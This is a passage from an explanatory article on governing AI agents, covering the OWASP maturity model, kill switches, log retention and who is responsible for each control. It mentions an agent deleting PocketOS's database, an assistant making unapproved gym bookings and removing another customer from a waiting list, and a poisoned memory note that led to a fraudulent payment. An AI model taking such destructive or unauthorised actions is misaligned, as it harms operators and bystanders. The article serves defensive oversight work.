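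| AT2 | An AI platform connected to the organisation's data, which cannot run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | Agents that staff build without programming |
| AT4 | Agents that write and run code |
| AT5 | Agents that the organisation built itself |

A second scale rates governance. At Level 0 the organisation has no policy for agents and keeps few logs, and at Level 1 it runs pilot projects without defined limits. Level 2 requires formal policies, a named owner and human approval of high-impact decisions. Level 3 adds continuous monitoring, kill switches (ways to halt an agent quickly) and policies that software can enforce.

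A grid of the two scales marks in red the combinations where governance is too weak for the agents in use. An organisation in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until its existing controls are enough. The second option is the most practical part of the model because a small business can carry it out in an afternoon.

The scales measure danger less reliably. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database ran code, which puts it at AT4, one level below a home-made agent that can only prepare payments. Dana's studio has no formal AI policy and would probably rate Level 0 or 1 even if its policy engine blocked every payment outside the supplier register. A large company could reach Level 2 partly by having people approve risky actions, a safeguard that proved weak in Anthropic's experiment.

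Saleme, in *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, calls the model the clearest two-axis picture the field has published, but objects that it doesn't record who validated an organisation's rating. This is a serious omission if customers or insurers rely on the rating, since an organisation that grades itself has an obvious reason to be generous. Accounts of the model also differ on the number of governance levels. Infosecurity Magazine and Saleme describe levels 0 to 3, while VPNCentral also lists a Level 4, so anyone who quotes a level should also give the version.

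### Stopping an agent and keeping the evidence

An operator who follows the advice to have a kill switch still has to decide what the switch should stop. If Dana's developer halts only the model, payments it has already scheduled will still leave her account, other agents may continue work it gave them, and anyone who copied its bank credential can still use it. A proper shutdown would also cancel the scheduled payments, pause the other agents and revoke the credential.

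The developer should copy the assistant's memory, settings and logs before restoring anything. Restoring the memory to an earlier state removes the false note about Corner Print, but it also removes the record of when the note arrived.

A person may be too slow to use the switch. If a faulty agent makes a £1,000 payment every two seconds and someone takes ten minutes to respond to the alarm, the agent will have made 300 payments, totalling £300,000. A software-enforced daily limit of £5,000 would stop it after five payments. Ariel Fogel, a co-lead of the OWASP report that contains the maturity model, similarly argues that monitoring has to work at the speed of the agents.

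In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate suggested live monitoring, alerts for unusual or unauthorised behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. A buyer can use this list to ask a supplier whether a product has each of these features. The operator still has to define unusual behaviour and decide how long to keep the logs.

A 30-day log may be too short to trace the fraud. The fraudster's email reached Dana in March, the assistant paid the false account in April, and Corner Print might not complain until May. By then the log would no longer contain the email that caused the loss. Keeping full logs for a year would preserve that email, but it would also store a year of private correspondence. Chang and colleagues list the logging of sensitive conversations as a risk in its own right, under surveillance. One compromise is to keep full logs briefly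 and a smaller record of each payment, with the source of its account number, for much longer.

OWASP also wants safety and security teams to respond to incidents together. Companies often assign model errors to one team and attacks to another, but they may not know early in an incident which one they are facing. If Dana's assistant pays an invoice twice, the cause could be a failed search or a second, fraudulent invoice. Two teams with separate logs could easily reach different conclusions.

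### Who is responsible for each control

The maker of the model, the providers of its tools and the organisation that deploys it can each prevent some failures and not others. Naming a risk doesn't assign it to any of them. At PocketOS, for example, several parties could have prevented the deletion or limited the damage:

| Party | What it could have done |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, which made the model | Trained it to stop and ask when a credential fails |
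| Cursor, which made the code editor | Required approval for any call that deletes data |
| Railway, which hosted the database | Delayed deletions through its programming interface and stored backups elsewhere |
| PocketOS, which used the agent | Kept the token out of the agent's reach and made its own recent backups |

When several parties could act, each may assume that another has. Contracts don't always assign responsibility to the party with the technical ability to act. An administrator may be responsible for the company's data, but Ravia says no setting available to administrators would have stopped EchoLeak.

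An agent can harm someone who has no connection with it. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate commented on an ABC News report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. The agency presented this as an example of an agent achieving its goal in an unintended way. The other customer had no agreement with the assistant's developer or user. The gym's software was the best place to prevent the harm, because it could have refused such changes whether a person or an agent requested them.

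The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners separates its advice on designing, developing and deploying agents, so builders and deployers can find the parts meant for them. New Business, a British business publication, advises organisations to decide, before connecting an agent to real systems or data, who reviews incidents and who can stop the agent. It adds that these people need the authority and the incentive to intervene. An employee who expects blame for halting a profitable agent may wait too long.

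These decisions cover only the organisation's own staff. Dana would also need to agree with her developer on who watches for alerts at weekends, and ask her bank how quickly it can recall a payment and who bears the loss if it can't.

### Whether anyone has to follow the guidance

OWASP's documents are voluntary. Mittelstand Cafe's *Top 10 für LLM-Anwendungen 2026* (2026), a German article based on a software vendor's press material, describes OWASP's lists as recommendations from an open expert community, not law. The six agencies' guidance is also advisory. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* explains that it covers both attacks on agents and risks from the agents' own behaviour. That includes cases like the gym booking, but the guidance does not require operators to prevent them.

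NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, helps organisations govern, map, measure and manage risks from AI in general. Chang and colleagues consider it a good basis for strategy but too broad for the daily work of finding and responding to threats. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their comparison in response to NIST's request for information on the security of agents. New Business also points readers to ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard with baseline security requirements for AI systems, including agents.

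Voluntary guidance can become binding if a customer writes it into a contract. Vague recommendations then cause more trouble, because a supplier required to "address" T12 could add a vote among three copies of one model and claim to have complied.

Evidence that the guidance reduces harm is harder to find than evidence that people read it. OWASP reports that the 2026 LLM Top 10 was downloaded more than 10,000 times within 48 hours and that its project has over 30,000 members on LinkedIn. Better evidence would come from comparing similar organisations that did and didn't follow the guidance, or from attacking the same agents before and after a team applied it. Researchers have run such tests on individual defences such as Progent and CaMeL, so operators have stronger grounds for choosing one of those than for aiming for a particular maturity level.

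### The case for short lists

No top-ten list could fully meet some of these criticisms, but a manager who has never heard of memory poisoning is more likely to read ten entries than 193. The OWASP Foundation describes its web application list as an awareness document, according to Mittelstand Cafe, and OWASP presents the Agentic Top 10 as a "clear starting point".

Detailed instructions also go out of date quickly. VPNCentral reports that OWASP surveyed 53 open agent projects in April 2026 and found that seven released new versions at least daily. A guide to the exact settings of such a project could be wrong within a week. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the Agentic Top 10 should last longer because it describes categories of risk rather than particular products. Even Chang and colleagues, who want more detail, decided against cataloguing attackers' exact procedures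 because these are too numerous and change too fast.

Publishing more guidance can also make it harder to act on. Sotiropoulos said at the launch of the maturity model that OWASP's frequent publications impose a "cognitive tax" on readers. He suggested that organisations find their most advanced agents, start with the riskiest, and either invest in better controls or restrict what those agents can do.

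This is a good defence of keeping the list short, but OWASP also advertises the Agentic Top 10 as "practical, actionable guidance" in an "operational format", and readers can reasonably hold it to that. Some specific advice also ages slowly. A method for choosing a payment limit, calculating how many tests to run or preserving evidence before a rollback doesn't depend on current software. Dana's rule that money may go only to accounts in her supplier register would still work if her developer replaced the model, the framework and every protocol the assistant uses.
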